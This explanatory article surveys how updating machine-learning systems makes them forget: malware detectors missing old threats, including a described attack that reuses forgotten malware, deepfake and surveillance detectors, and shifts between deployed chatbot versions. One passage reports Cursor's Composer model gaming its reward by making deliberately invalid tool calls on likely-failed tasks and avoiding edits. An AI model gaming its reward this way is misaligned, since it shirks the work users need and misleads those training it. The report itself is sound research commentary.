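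The method needs the previous model but no old data, and an owner can combine it with replay or a weight penalty. Adding it to synaptic intelligence on ELSA cut the rate of newly missed malware from 3.40% to 1.19%. Across the detection tests, it often cut the rate by at least half. The improvement was smaller when the network had to identify 100 malware families. With synaptic intelligence and replay, for example, negative flips fell from 9.8% to 7.4%.

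A detector can have a low negative flip rate because it catches little malware, which leaves little for an update to start missing. When Ghiani and colleagues tested a deeper network that reads an app's low-level instructions, positive-congruent training reduced newly missed malware from 7.1% to 3.4% per update, but it also reduced the share of malware caught from 76.3% to 63.9%.

The penalty may cause this by preserving the old version's mistakes, since with α = 1 it discourages changes even on malware that the old version missed. Part of the difference could also come from the alarm threshold, because the detector produced fewer false alarms. A fair test would adjust each version to the same false alarm rate before comparing how much malware the versions catch.

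Learning without Forgetting, which also uses distillation, had nearly as few new misses as positive-congruent training and caught more malware on both collections. The extra weight for previously correct answers may therefore contribute little. In Ghiani and colleagues' tests of the settings, β had less effect on how much malware was newly missed when α was high.

Krisiloff reduced negative flips without losing accuracy. Adding 100 decision trees to the existing 1,000, instead of building a new model, cut the new errors from 246 to 113 and left accuracy at 99.34%. Giving less weight to examples that the old version had misclassified reduced the negative flip rate to 0.09% and raised accuracy to 99.38%. Krisiloff suggests that this helped because some of those examples had wrong labels. These tests kept all the original training data, which makes them easier than continual learning with a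 small buffer.

Protecting old decisions is most valuable where old threats are likely to return. Ghiani and colleagues accept that where malware quickly becomes obsolete, an owner may do better to concentrate on new threats. Positive-congruent training, which aims to keep decisions consistent, substantially lowered the share of malware caught among apps from current and future periods in TESSERACT, from 70.8% to 61.9%.

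### The retrograde attack

An attacker could exploit forgetting by reusing malware that a detector used to catch, either unchanged or slightly modified. This takes less work than developing something new. Rahman, Coull and colleagues call it a *retrograde malware attack*. *MalCL* (2025), a paper on generative replay for malware, describes the same threat and argues that evasion becomes more likely as more time passes since the original training.

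To choose such an attack deliberately, the attacker must know which detector the target uses and which old threats its current version misses. The attacker could identify those threats from the detector's verdicts on old files, without access to its weights or training data. The attacker would also have to know whether the target's version is up to date, since the next update could restore the detector's ability to catch them. An attacker without this information could guess that older malware is more likely to get through, but each failed attempt might alert the defender. Old malware may also fail for other reasons, such as the target having fixed the flaw it exploits.

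Other defences limit the damage. Many products combine machine learning with *signatures*, fixed patterns that identify known threats. Ghiani and colleagues note that signatures keep catching malware that vendors have already seen but miss slightly modified versions. The learned detector therefore matters most against those versions. FireEye also used blacklists, hand-written rules and outside intelligence to compensate for its models' mistakes.

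Vendors sometimes remove old signatures too. In November 2025, the makers of the open-source scanner ClamAV (2025) announced that they would retire signatures they no longer considered useful, because the growing database had become expensive to distribute. They removed the signatures in December and promised to monitor threats and restore signatures as needed. If a retired threat returns, some users may be exposed before its signature is restored. The risk is similar to that of a neural network forgetting old malware, although ClamAV's removal was deliberate and involved no retraining.

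There seems to be no well-documented case of an attacker exploiting catastrophic forgetting in this way. *MADAR* and *MalCL* both present the attack as a scenario. There is better evidence that real antivirus products can stop detecting malware they once caught. Ghiani and colleagues cite *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) for this observation. But that work did not focus on machine learning, so the cause may not have been forgetting.

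The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers do not deliberately reuse malware that a retrained detector has forgotten. To prove such an attack, an investigator would have to show that an earlier version of the detector caught the file, that an update caused the miss, and that the attacker chose the file for that reason. Botacin and colleagues note that antivirus evaluations often compare only detection rates and neglect regression, so few testers check whether an earlier version caught a file that the current one misses. Forgetting can also do harm when no attacker plans to exploit it, because old malware families return anyway.

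### When a small average loss is serious

In the invented example from the first section, a detector updated for three tactics in turn catches 62% of tactic A, 85% of tactic B and 95% of tactic C. Suppose A has nearly disappeared and makes up 1% of current attacks, while B makes up 9% and C 90%. The detector then catches 93.8% of attacks overall, so its owner has little reason to worry. If attackers notice the weakness and A grows to half of all attacks, with C making up the rest, the detection rate falls to 78.5% even though the model has not changed.

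An attacker who always uses tactic A succeeds in 38% of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 76%, compared with 14% for tactic C. Real attempts are rarely independent, because variants of the same malware share features and a detector that catches one will often catch the next. Still, an attacker may need only one success, so defenders usually have to stop every attempt.

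This changes which update method is better. Suppose another method produced a detector that caught 78%, 80% and 82% of the three tactics, with the same false alarm rate. Its unweighted average would be 80%, slightly below the first detector's 80.7%. But an attacker who knew each detector's weakness would get past the second detector 22% of the time and the first 38% of the time. The first detector would be better if attackers seldom used tactic A, either because they didn't know about the weakness or because A no longer served their purpose.

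The published averages therefore do not show how much the gap of about three points between naive updating and cumulative retraining on EMBER matters. If the detector makes slightly more errors in every family, an attacker gains little by returning to old malware, but if it has completely forgotten a few families, an attacker who finds one could evade detection almost every time. Even after its worst monthly update, the naively updated network was 91.3% accurate on average, which rules out widespread forgetting but not the loss of a small family.

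Overall accuracy also combines results for malware and benign software. In *MADAR*'s Android collection, nine apps in ten are benign, so a detector that labeled everything benign would be about 90% accurate. A 0.4-point drop in accuracy would mean a four-point drop in the share of malware caught if all the extra errors were missed malware. If they were all false alarms, that share would stay the same, but users would have more legitimate apps blocked. A vendor deciding whether to accept an update needs separate detection rates for each old family or tactic, as well as the false alarm rate.

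### Game-playing agents and old opponents

Developers of game-playing AI have encountered a similar problem in *self-play*, where an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Suppose an agent always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. It learns to play paper by training against that version, then scissors by training against the paper player. Each version beats its predecessor, so a test against only the latest opponent would show steady progress, even though the third version loses to the first.

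DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, dealt with this by keeping frozen copies of earlier agents in a training league. The main agents continued to play against these copies, and they played more often against opponents they tended to lose to, including old ones they could once beat. Other agents in the league trained specifically to find the main agents' weaknesses.

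A detector's owner could use the same idea to decide which examples to replay. The hypothetical detector misses 38% of tactic A, 15% of B and 5% of C. If the owner divided 1,000 replayed examples in proportion to these rates, about 655 would go to A, 259 to B and 86 to C. If A's detection rate then recovered, A would get a smaller share at the next update. Testers could take the role of the agents that look for weaknesses by searching for missed variants before each release.

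An archive of old malware contains only the variants that someone collected, so it can't supply unlimited new examples the way a frozen game-playing agent can supply new games. Malware labels can also be wrong, unlike the rules and results of a game. Krisiloff's detector improved when training gave *less* weight to examples that the old version had misclassified. An owner who gives more weight to badly detected tactics should therefore first check that the apparent misses are really malware.

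## Deepfake, face-spoofing and person-tracking systems updated in sequence

Deepfake detectors have much the same problem as malware scanners. New generators leave different traces in their images, so detectors need updates, but they must still recognize images from old generators, which anyone can keep using. Several recent studies update detectors on images from one generator after another, in order of release, as the malware studies do with monthly files.

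### Eleven deepfake generators in date order

In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 11 collections of real and fake faces, in the order the fakes became public between January 2019 and September 2023. The first four collections contain face swaps and similar manipulations of real videos. Most of the later ones contain faces generated from scratch. The detector started as a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers repeated each sequence five times with different random seeds.

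With naive updating, average accuracy on the generators seen so far fell to 46.6% by the fifth update, the first with fully generated faces, and recovered only modestly afterwards. A detector that had learned the fifth generator perfectly but called every image in the first four tests real would have averaged about 44%, so the drop probably came from missing old fakes rather than flagging real people. The evidence is clearer for the third collection, Celeb-DF, on which accuracy was 14.0% after the tenth update. Because 87% of that test's images are fake, the detector cannot have caught more than about 16% of the fakes.

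Cumulative retraining kept average accuracy close to 99% throughout. EWC did little better than naive updating. DER++ and GradMatch both ended at about 88% with 3,000 stored images. GradMatch is a replay method that stores examples whose combined gradient best matches that of a larger set.

The best continual-learning method, SOYO, ended at an average accuracy of about 93%, which means about seven times as many errors as 99%. It freezes the pretrained network and learns a separate prompt for each generator. A selector then predicts which prompt to use for each new image. SOYO stores a compact statistical summary of old images' features so that it can train the selector without the images themselves. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on every earlier generator, while DER++ fell below 80% on some.

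Ordering the generators by date makes this test more realistic than benchmarks that order them by difficulty, but the newest generator is from 2023. For several generators, the real and fake training faces came from different collections, so a detector could partly learn to tell the collections apart, which would not help it outside the experiment.

### Uneven losses across demographic groups

Das and colleagues trained every detector with only "real" and "fake" labels, but their test images also had annotations for gender, five age groups and ten skin tones. One of their four fairness measures is the gap between a detector's accuracy on its best group and on its worst. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, on the first generator's test images. The detectors in every row except the first had completed all 11 updates.

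| Detector | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first update only | 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Cumulative retraining | 0.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Naive updating | 11.9 | 10.4 | 41.4 |
| EWC | 8.6 | 10.9 | 45.7 |
| DER++ | 2.9 | 21.5 | 28.8 |
| GradMatch | 3.3 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| SOYO | 1.2 | 13.7 | 54.7 |

SOYO's overall accuracy on this test was above 90%, but a 54.7-point gap means that its accuracy on the skin tone it handled worst was at most about 45%.

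The gap depends on only two groups, and some skin tones are rare in the data, so a few images can change it a lot. Another measure takes the difference between each group's detection rate for fakes and the overall rate, then averages it over all the groups. For skin tone, this average was 20.6 points with naive updating, 9.4 with SOYO, 6.4 with GradMatch and 0.3 with cumulative retraining. All six continual-learning methods in the study did better than naive updating on this measure.

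According to the paper's subtitle, continual learning "intensifies unfairness". This is mostly true compared with the detector after its first update, which was so accurate that large gaps between groups were hardly possible. Compared with naive updating, it is true only for some groups and measures. A small gap can also result from poor detection. Naive updating had a smaller age gap than DER++, possibly because it missed so many fakes of people of all ages.

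An obvious explanation for uneven forgetting is that some groups are rare in the training data. Das and colleagues checked this in three ways, and the results support it only in part:

- *Replay.* Each group's share of GradMatch's buffer followed its share of the training data, so rare groups got less replay.
- *Weight penalties.* The researchers compared the weights that matter for each group with the weights that EWC protects. The match was better for women with dark skin, who made up about 12% of the data, than for women with medium skin (34%) or men with dark skin (19%).
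- *Prompts.* SOYO picked the right generator's prompt for fewer than half of the images of people with dark skin, but for 50–60% of those of people with light skin, who were rarer in the data.

Balancing the buffer might therefore help with replay, but it would not correct SOYO's choice of prompts. Das and colleagues suspect that updates erase features that matter mainly for particular groups. They measured correlations and did not test the idea by changing the data.

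Low overall forgetting did not guarantee equal treatment of demographic groups either. With DER++, accuracy on Celeb-DF fell by only about six points, but the gap between age groups grew more than on any other dataset. An owner needs to measure results separately for each group on each old generator, which requires test images with demographic labels. Such labels are sensitive, and Das and colleagues note that storing them may not be possible.

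### Why weight penalties helped in one study

EWC looks much better in an earlier study. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) simulated monthly updates from 2018 to 2025, using six datasets and four networks small enough to run on a phone. Each update used 160, 320 or 800 images. The study included more than 600 simulations with different methods and settings.

The table shows the final AUC across all six datasets with 800 images per update. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CLS-ER is a replay method that also keeps two running averages of the model's weights.

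| Method | MobileNetV4 | ViT-Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 | FastViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 0.593 | 0.777 | 0.636 | 0.502 |
| EWC | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.477 |
| Replay | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.766 | 0.558 |
| Replay with EWC | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.636 |
| CLS-ER | 0.703 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.705 |
| All datasets together | 0.871 | 0.960 | 0.861 | 0.726 |

Across the four networks and three update sizes, EWC beat naive updating in 10 of 12 comparisons and beat plain replay in 6. The best methods came fairly close to training on everything together, using about 1% as many images. But the best method varied by network, so the study doesn't support adopting any one method without testing.

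The design probably explains much of EWC's success. The simulation kept drawing from old datasets as it added new ones. It drew the newest about half the time, the one before it about a quarter of the time, and so on. Even after all six had appeared, the oldest still made up about 1.6% of draws. Every method, even naive updating, therefore kept receiving some old data. EWC only had to slow forgetting between these draws, whereas it received no old data in the sequence used by Das and colleagues. The replay buffers were also tiny, sometimes only ten batches, which made replay a weak competitor.

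The settings favoured EWC in the runs with 320 images per update, where the learning rate for naive updating was 100 times the rate for EWC. A higher rate usually causes more forgetting, so EWC's penalty cannot explain the whole difference in those runs.

A third study, *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that small updates are not enough for EWC to prevent forgetting, even though its approximation is most accurate when the weights move little. Each update after the initial training used between 100 and 1,000 images, with old data available only to methods that stored it. The researchers put 27 image generators in date order, from October 2017 to August 2024, and updated the detector only when its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%, which happened 13 times. The table shows accuracy after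 the last update and the average fall in accuracy on earlier generators since the detector learned each one.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Average fall on earlier generators |
|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 73.9% | 23.0 points |
| Synaptic intelligence | 75.3% | 17.4 points |
| EWC | 78.1% | 21.5 points |
| Replay of 10% of old data | 90.7% | 12.1 points |
| The paper's own method | 92.3% | 8.9 points |
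| Cumulative retraining | 96.0% | 1.8 points |

The paper's own method starts with a weight penalty that also accounts for interactions between weights. Alone, this scored 79.1%, only one point above EWC. Blending the old and new weights after each update, as *FreeMOCA* does for malware, raised the score to 86.0%. After the tenth task, the blend is nine-tenths old and one-tenth new. Distorting the new training images in varied ways raised the score to 91.0%, and replaying 500 old images added the last 1.3 points.

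Changes in file format may account for some of the apparent forgetting in this study. Accuracy with naive updating fell from 74.3% to 51.9% after the update for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first generator in the sequence whose images were JPEG files instead of PNG. It returned to 73.9% two updates later, when the training images were PNG files again. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression interferes with detectors that rely on fine image detail. The detector may therefore have learned features of compression as well as of the generators.

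The choice of measure also affects how severe forgetting looks. Suppose a detector flags any image that scores above 0.5, and it scores old fakes at 0.9 and old real images at 0.1. If an update lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.05, the detector misses every old fake, but its AUC is still 1 because every fake still outscores every real image. Das and colleagues' accuracy figures include such failures, while Fontana and colleagues' AUC figures leave them out. Lowering the threshold would fix the problem in this example, but could cause false alarms on other kinds of image.

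### Detecting future generators

A detector would need fewer updates if it could recognise fakes from future generators. In Fontana and colleagues' simulations, average AUC on datasets not yet introduced was close to 0.5 (chance level) for every method and network, and the highest AUC on the next dataset in any run was 0.594. They conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature and that no detector can generalise to future generators without further training.

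Other results contradict the strong form of this claim. Only 13 of the 26 later generators in Wang and colleagues' sequence triggered an update, so the detector could often handle a new generator with what it had already learned. Fontana and colleagues used small networks and few training images. Their sequence also moved from videos of faces to general pictures, so the near-chance scores could come from that change of subject as well as from the new generators. Transfer seems to depend on how closely a new generator resembles earlier ones and on how much the detector learned in pretraining.

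### Continuing from old weights or resetting them

An owner who has kept all the old data still has to choose which weights each round of cumulative retraining starts from. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) compared two options on 36 image generators released between 2017 and 2024, adding four at a time. One continued from the current weights, and the other reset the network to its original pretrained weights before each round. Both trained on the same accumulated data.

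The table shows average AUC on the generators seen so far and on the next four generators, for the strongest and weakest of the four networks. Harmonic replay uses fewer images from each generator as it ages, so a generator added four rounds ago contributes a quarter of its original images.

| Method | DINOv2, seen | DINOv2, next | ResNet-50, seen | ResNet-50, next | Images per update, relative to cumulative |
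|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 23% |
| Replay of 10,000 images | 0.981 | 0.924 | 0.868 | 0.811 | 30% |
| Harmonic replay | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.896 | 0.834 | 43% |
| Cumulative, weights reset | 0.978 | 0.912 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 100% |
| Cumulative, weights kept | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.920 | 0.851 | 100% |

Keeping the weights was better for all four networks, and resetting them lowered AUC on the next generators by an average of 3.4 points out of 100. Ash and Adams found that continuing from old weights reduced accuracy, but they compared it with training a network from random weights until it fitted the data, whereas the reset networks here started from pretrained weights and passed through the accumulated data only once.

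The reset detectors may have had too little training. By the last round, a detector that kept its weights had also trained on the earliest images in every previous round. In a separate experiment, Pellegrini and colleagues increased training from one pass to four, which raised AUC on the next generators by an average of 3.6 points, about as much as resetting had lowered it. In a fair test, the reset detector would get enough passes to catch up. The result shows that keeping old weights saves computation, but not that it gives a better detector when computation is plentiful.

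Harmonic replay performed almost as well as cumulative retraining and used less than half as many images. The researchers argue that reducing the influence of old generators makes sense because their images become easier to recognise. That approach is reasonable for average performance but risky if evaders return to the oldest generators, which get the least replay.

### Training against one image attack after another

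Some evaders make small changes to an image that people hardly notice but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Later training can erase the resulting resistance, as it can any other learned ability.

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained image classifiers against two attacks in turn. The weaker attack alters an image in one step, and the stronger one refines the alteration over many steps. In some sequences, the second round of training used unaltered images instead. The table shows accuracy against the *first* attack after the second round. AIR is the paper's own method.

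| Sequence | Adversarial training alone | With EWC | AIR | Both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: strong attack, then weak | 2.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Digits: strong attack, then unaltered images | 3.7% | 92.0% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Digits: weak attack, then strong | 96.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Photographs: strong attack, then weak | 17.1% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| Photographs: strong attack, then unaltered images | 15.2% | 30.3% | 41.2% | 44.9% |
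| Photographs: weak attack, then strong | 34.9% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 49.8% |

Training on the weak attack nearly wiped out resistance to the strong one. On digits, the reverse order did almost no harm, probably because resisting the strong attack also requires resisting the weak one. The second and fifth rows matter most for routine maintenance because they show that an update with no altered images can remove a defence, even if the owner only meant to improve ordinary accuracy.

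AIR needs no stored attack images. It makes two kinds of copy of the new training images, some with random noise and distortions and others blended in pairs, and uses distillation to keep the new model's outputs on these copies close to the old model's. This works if the copies resemble old attacks closely enough to show how the old model handled them. On photographs, AIR reduced accuracy against the newer attack. After training against the strong attack and then the weak one, the model's accuracy against the weak attack was 52.3% with AIR and 60.2% without it.

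*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the defender has only a few examples of each new attack and little memory. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second model for altered images:

1. Train the second model on one initial attack, then freeze the layers that compute its features.
2. For each new attack, add a fresh set of output classes. With ten kinds of object, class 3 under the second new attack becomes class 23.
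3. Train only the new outputs, and store one average feature vector per class for each attack to stand in for the old examples.
4. To classify an image, ignore which attack the output belongs to, so that 3, 13 and 23 all mean class 3. A small third model decides how much weight to give the original classifier and the second model.

In the paper's experiments, the defence beat the comparison methods, and its performance levelled off as attacks accumulated. The design assumes that someone supplies correctly labelled examples of each attack, collected by web crawlers, security staff or users. The attackers know the original classifier's structure but not the defence, and they aim their alterations at the original classifier. An attacker who could probe the whole system might find alterations that fool both models.

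### Fake faces at a camera and people across cameras

Findings about deepfake detection only partly apply to surveillance systems, which use their own cameras and often compare people instead of sorting images into two classes. The examples below illustrate these differences by applying the mechanisms of forgetting to three tasks. They are not experimental results.

*Face-spoofing detection* checks whether the face in front of a camera is a live person or an imitation, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Like deepfake detection, it is a domain-incremental problem, but both the cameras and the imitations can change. Suppose the detector's owner has old examples of printed photographs from camera 1 and new examples of masks from camera 2. Replaying the old examples might preserve detection of photographs at camera 1 without training the detector to recognize them at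 camera 2. A test on the old images would then show no forgetting, even though printed photographs fooled the detector at camera 2. The JPEG problem in Wang and colleagues' study is similar because the images changed along with the generator.

*Person re-identification* means deciding whether images from different cameras show the same person. The system uses a neural network to compute features for each new image, then looks for stored images with similar features. The people it must match are usually not in the training data, so forgetting appears as worse matching on images from earlier cameras or conditions, not as the loss of a named class.

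Re-identification can also fail after an update without any forgetting. Suppose the old network gives person P the features (1, 0) and person Q the features (0, 1), and the updated network gives them the reverse. The new network still separates P from Q perfectly, but a system that compares a new image of P with features stored from the old network will identify P as Q. The owner can recompute the stored features if the original images still exist. If privacy rules required deleting the images, distillation during the update could keep the new features close to the old ones, though it would somewhat limit new learning. The owner should test new images against both features from the new network and the old features in storage.

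*Recognition after a change of clothes* is especially easy to damage with an update. In footage from a single day, clothing is a good way to tell people apart, and training will reward a network for using it. Suppose a system adds up two similarity scores, with a weight of 0.3 on clothing and 0.7 on face and build. An update on same-day footage changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The system now looks for someone who has changed clothes:

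| Candidate | Clothing similarity | Face and build similarity | Score before update | Score after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right person, in new clothes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| A stranger in similar clothes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

After the update, the stranger replaces the right person as the top match, even though same-day matching may have improved. Replay could protect the older skill only if the buffer holds images of the same people on different days, and a random sample of single images might contain few such pairs. The mistake also harms the stranger, whom the system now takes for someone else. The findings of Das and colleagues are a reason to check whether such mistakes fall mainly on particular groups.

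### Evaders who respond and labels that are wrong

The experiments described so far fix the order of attacks in advance, so no attacker reacts to an update. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a commercial detector whose attackers do react. Their company, BitMind, builds it from the results of an open competition. Some participants submit detectors, while others submit fake images and videos and earn more when these fool the current detectors. The company then uses the winning designs and the new fakes to train its product.

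On a fixed test of recent generators, successive versions of the image detector improved from an AUC of 0.842 in November 2025 to 0.902 in April 2026, and the video detector improved from 0.864 to 0.936. The April versions also caught 92.3% of fake images and 80.0% of fake videos that participants made more than two months later. These figures come from the vendor, and the later test contained no real media, so it could not measure false alarms. In a separate test of videos that had circulated on social media, the video detector caught only 24% of fakes when its threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms.

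The study shows that regular updates can keep up with people who are paid to evade a detector, but not whether the updates cause forgetting, because the researchers compared versions only on recent generators. The April image model scored an AUC of only 0.674 on single frames from DFDC, a collection of face swaps from 2019. That could be forgetting, but BitMind did not deliberately train on this collection, and the paper gives no earlier version's score on it. Running the archived versions on the same set of older fakes would show whether the updates caused forgetting.

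Another advantage the competition has over a surveillance system is that its organisers know every submission is fake. A camera's owner usually learns about an evasion only if the system flags it or someone reports it later. Suppose 1,000 people use an old tactic and the system catches 62% of them. If the owner treats the rest as genuine, 380 evasions enter the archive with the wrong label. Cumulative retraining and replay would then both train the system on data in which more than a third of the examples of that tactic are labelled genuine. Keeping more old data helps only if the labels are right, so the owner also needs to run staged tests, where the true answer is known, and repeat them for old tactics after every update.

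## What is known from systems in use

BitMind could run its archived detectors on old fakes to find out whether an update caused forgetting. Outsiders rarely can, because they see a system's current answers but not its earlier weights or training data. When a service stops doing something it used to do, forgetting is only one possible cause. The inputs may have changed, or the operator may have changed the standing instructions sent with each request or deliberately traded one ability for another.

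*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes of changes in a deployed model's behaviour. A company that hosts a language model may install new software, compress the model to save money or switch to a lighter one at busy times. The paper also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with modified instructions. Modifying the instructions can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

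Detecting that a deployed model has changed is much easier than finding out why. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so a statistical test compares their averages at different times. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The method can't distinguish retraining from a change of software, and it doesn't measure whether the model got better or worse.

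### Cursor's five-hour update cycle

Operators know what they changed, but few describe it in detail. An exception is the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which retrains its model, Composer, on users' reactions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Release a version and collect billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
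2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. Release the new version if the results are good.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The short cycle also keeps the training fully or almost fully on-policy, because users are reacting to the version that the company is about to update.

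The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved model, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

The company also disclosed two failures, both cases of reward gaming. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed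 and changed the reward.

To a user, a model that can still edit code but has stopped doing so looks much like one that has forgotten how, but the remedy depends on which has happened. Replaying old examples would not have helped here, because the reward favoured asking questions.

Cursor's account shows that an operator can update a model this often and still improve it by the measures it tracks. It is much weaker evidence about forgetting, because it includes no scores for older abilities across successive versions. At full pace, the cycle would produce about 1,750 updates a year, while most of the experiments on on-policy training covered one update or a few. Regression tests could also miss small losses that add up. Losses of a tenth of a point per update would total ten points in three weeks. Users' reactions also reveal little about skills they rarely ask for.

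### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known outside study of a changing AI service. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how easily a tester can mistake a change in behaviour for a lost ability. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

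| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| The same without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
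| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Some of these changes were probably deliberate. OpenAI had good reason to make GPT-4 answer fewer sensitive questions, and the June version also resisted a popular jailbreak prompt better. A test that counted every unanswered question as a failure would record the added refusals as a loss.

The drop in coding performance came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code so that the code would display neatly in a chat window, but the marks stopped it from running. Without them, the June version's code was correct more often than the earlier version's. The code would still have failed for a company that fed it straight into another program.

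In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the results on primes. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always "composite". They concluded that neither model could really tell whether a number was prime and that only the default guess had changed.

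Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. This need not contradict the reply, because the two sets of composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas the study drew composites at random. About two-thirds of the composites in its range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called all numbers with such an ending composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the study's test but get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The March version's score therefore doesn't show that it could test for primes.

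The test on "happy" numbers gives clearer evidence of what changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When asked to reason step by step, the March version averaged 2,164 characters per answer and the June version averaged ten. Without that request, the June version did slightly better than the March one. Its score with the request fell because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. The study doesn't show whether a different prompt could still have made it do so.

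Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes its behaviour. They were right that this study showed no loss of capability, but the experiments on other language models show that fine-tuning can erase some capabilities too. As they acknowledge, the distinction is also little help to a user whose established prompts stop working.

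The medical exam results come closest to the negative flips described earlier. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so its answers to between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong. Random variation probably accounts for some of these. When the researchers put opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 3–7% of its answers differed.

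### Later comparisons of model versions

More recent comparisons also show that a new version can be better overall but worse at a particular skill. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), an AI judge scored models in 30 emotional-support conversations. Most model families improved steadily. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at recalling what the user had told it, but scored 2.44 points lower on holding back from giving advice. The overall scores did not show this drop, and GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss.

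*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compared successive GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus models on a set of hard science questions. The GPT and Gemini models became more accurate with each version and took fewer illegitimate shortcuts. Claude Opus also took fewer shortcuts up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more and was less accurate.

An updated model can fail a simple problem that its predecessor solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives the example of a teacher who holds five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly counted 33 classes. Its successor, Qwen3, treated the five classes as one per weekday and counted 13. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, so the error came from misinterpreting the question rather than from losing the ability to multiply.

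None of these comparisons establishes forgetting. They don't show whether the newer model started from the older one's weights, and a model trained from scratch can also fail on cases its predecessor got right. A developer may also have accepted a loss in one area for a gain in another.

Tests that a company has built around its old model tend to make the new one look worse. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search product whose developers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so later models could only match it or do worse. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Such tests are useful for deciding whether an update is safe to install, but they are a poor measure of which model is more capable.

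In very small tests, chance can look like a regression. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, and the function it wrote the next day failed a security-related test. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service. But language models can give different answers to the same request, so the researchers would have needed to repeat the request many times on both days to distinguish such a change from chance.

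### Face recognition before and after masks

Face masks allowed a rare before-and-after test of how systems adapt to a sudden change. In 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how well old and new versions of face recognition software worked on masked faces. It used the same photographs for both, so any change in the results came from the software and not from drift in the data.

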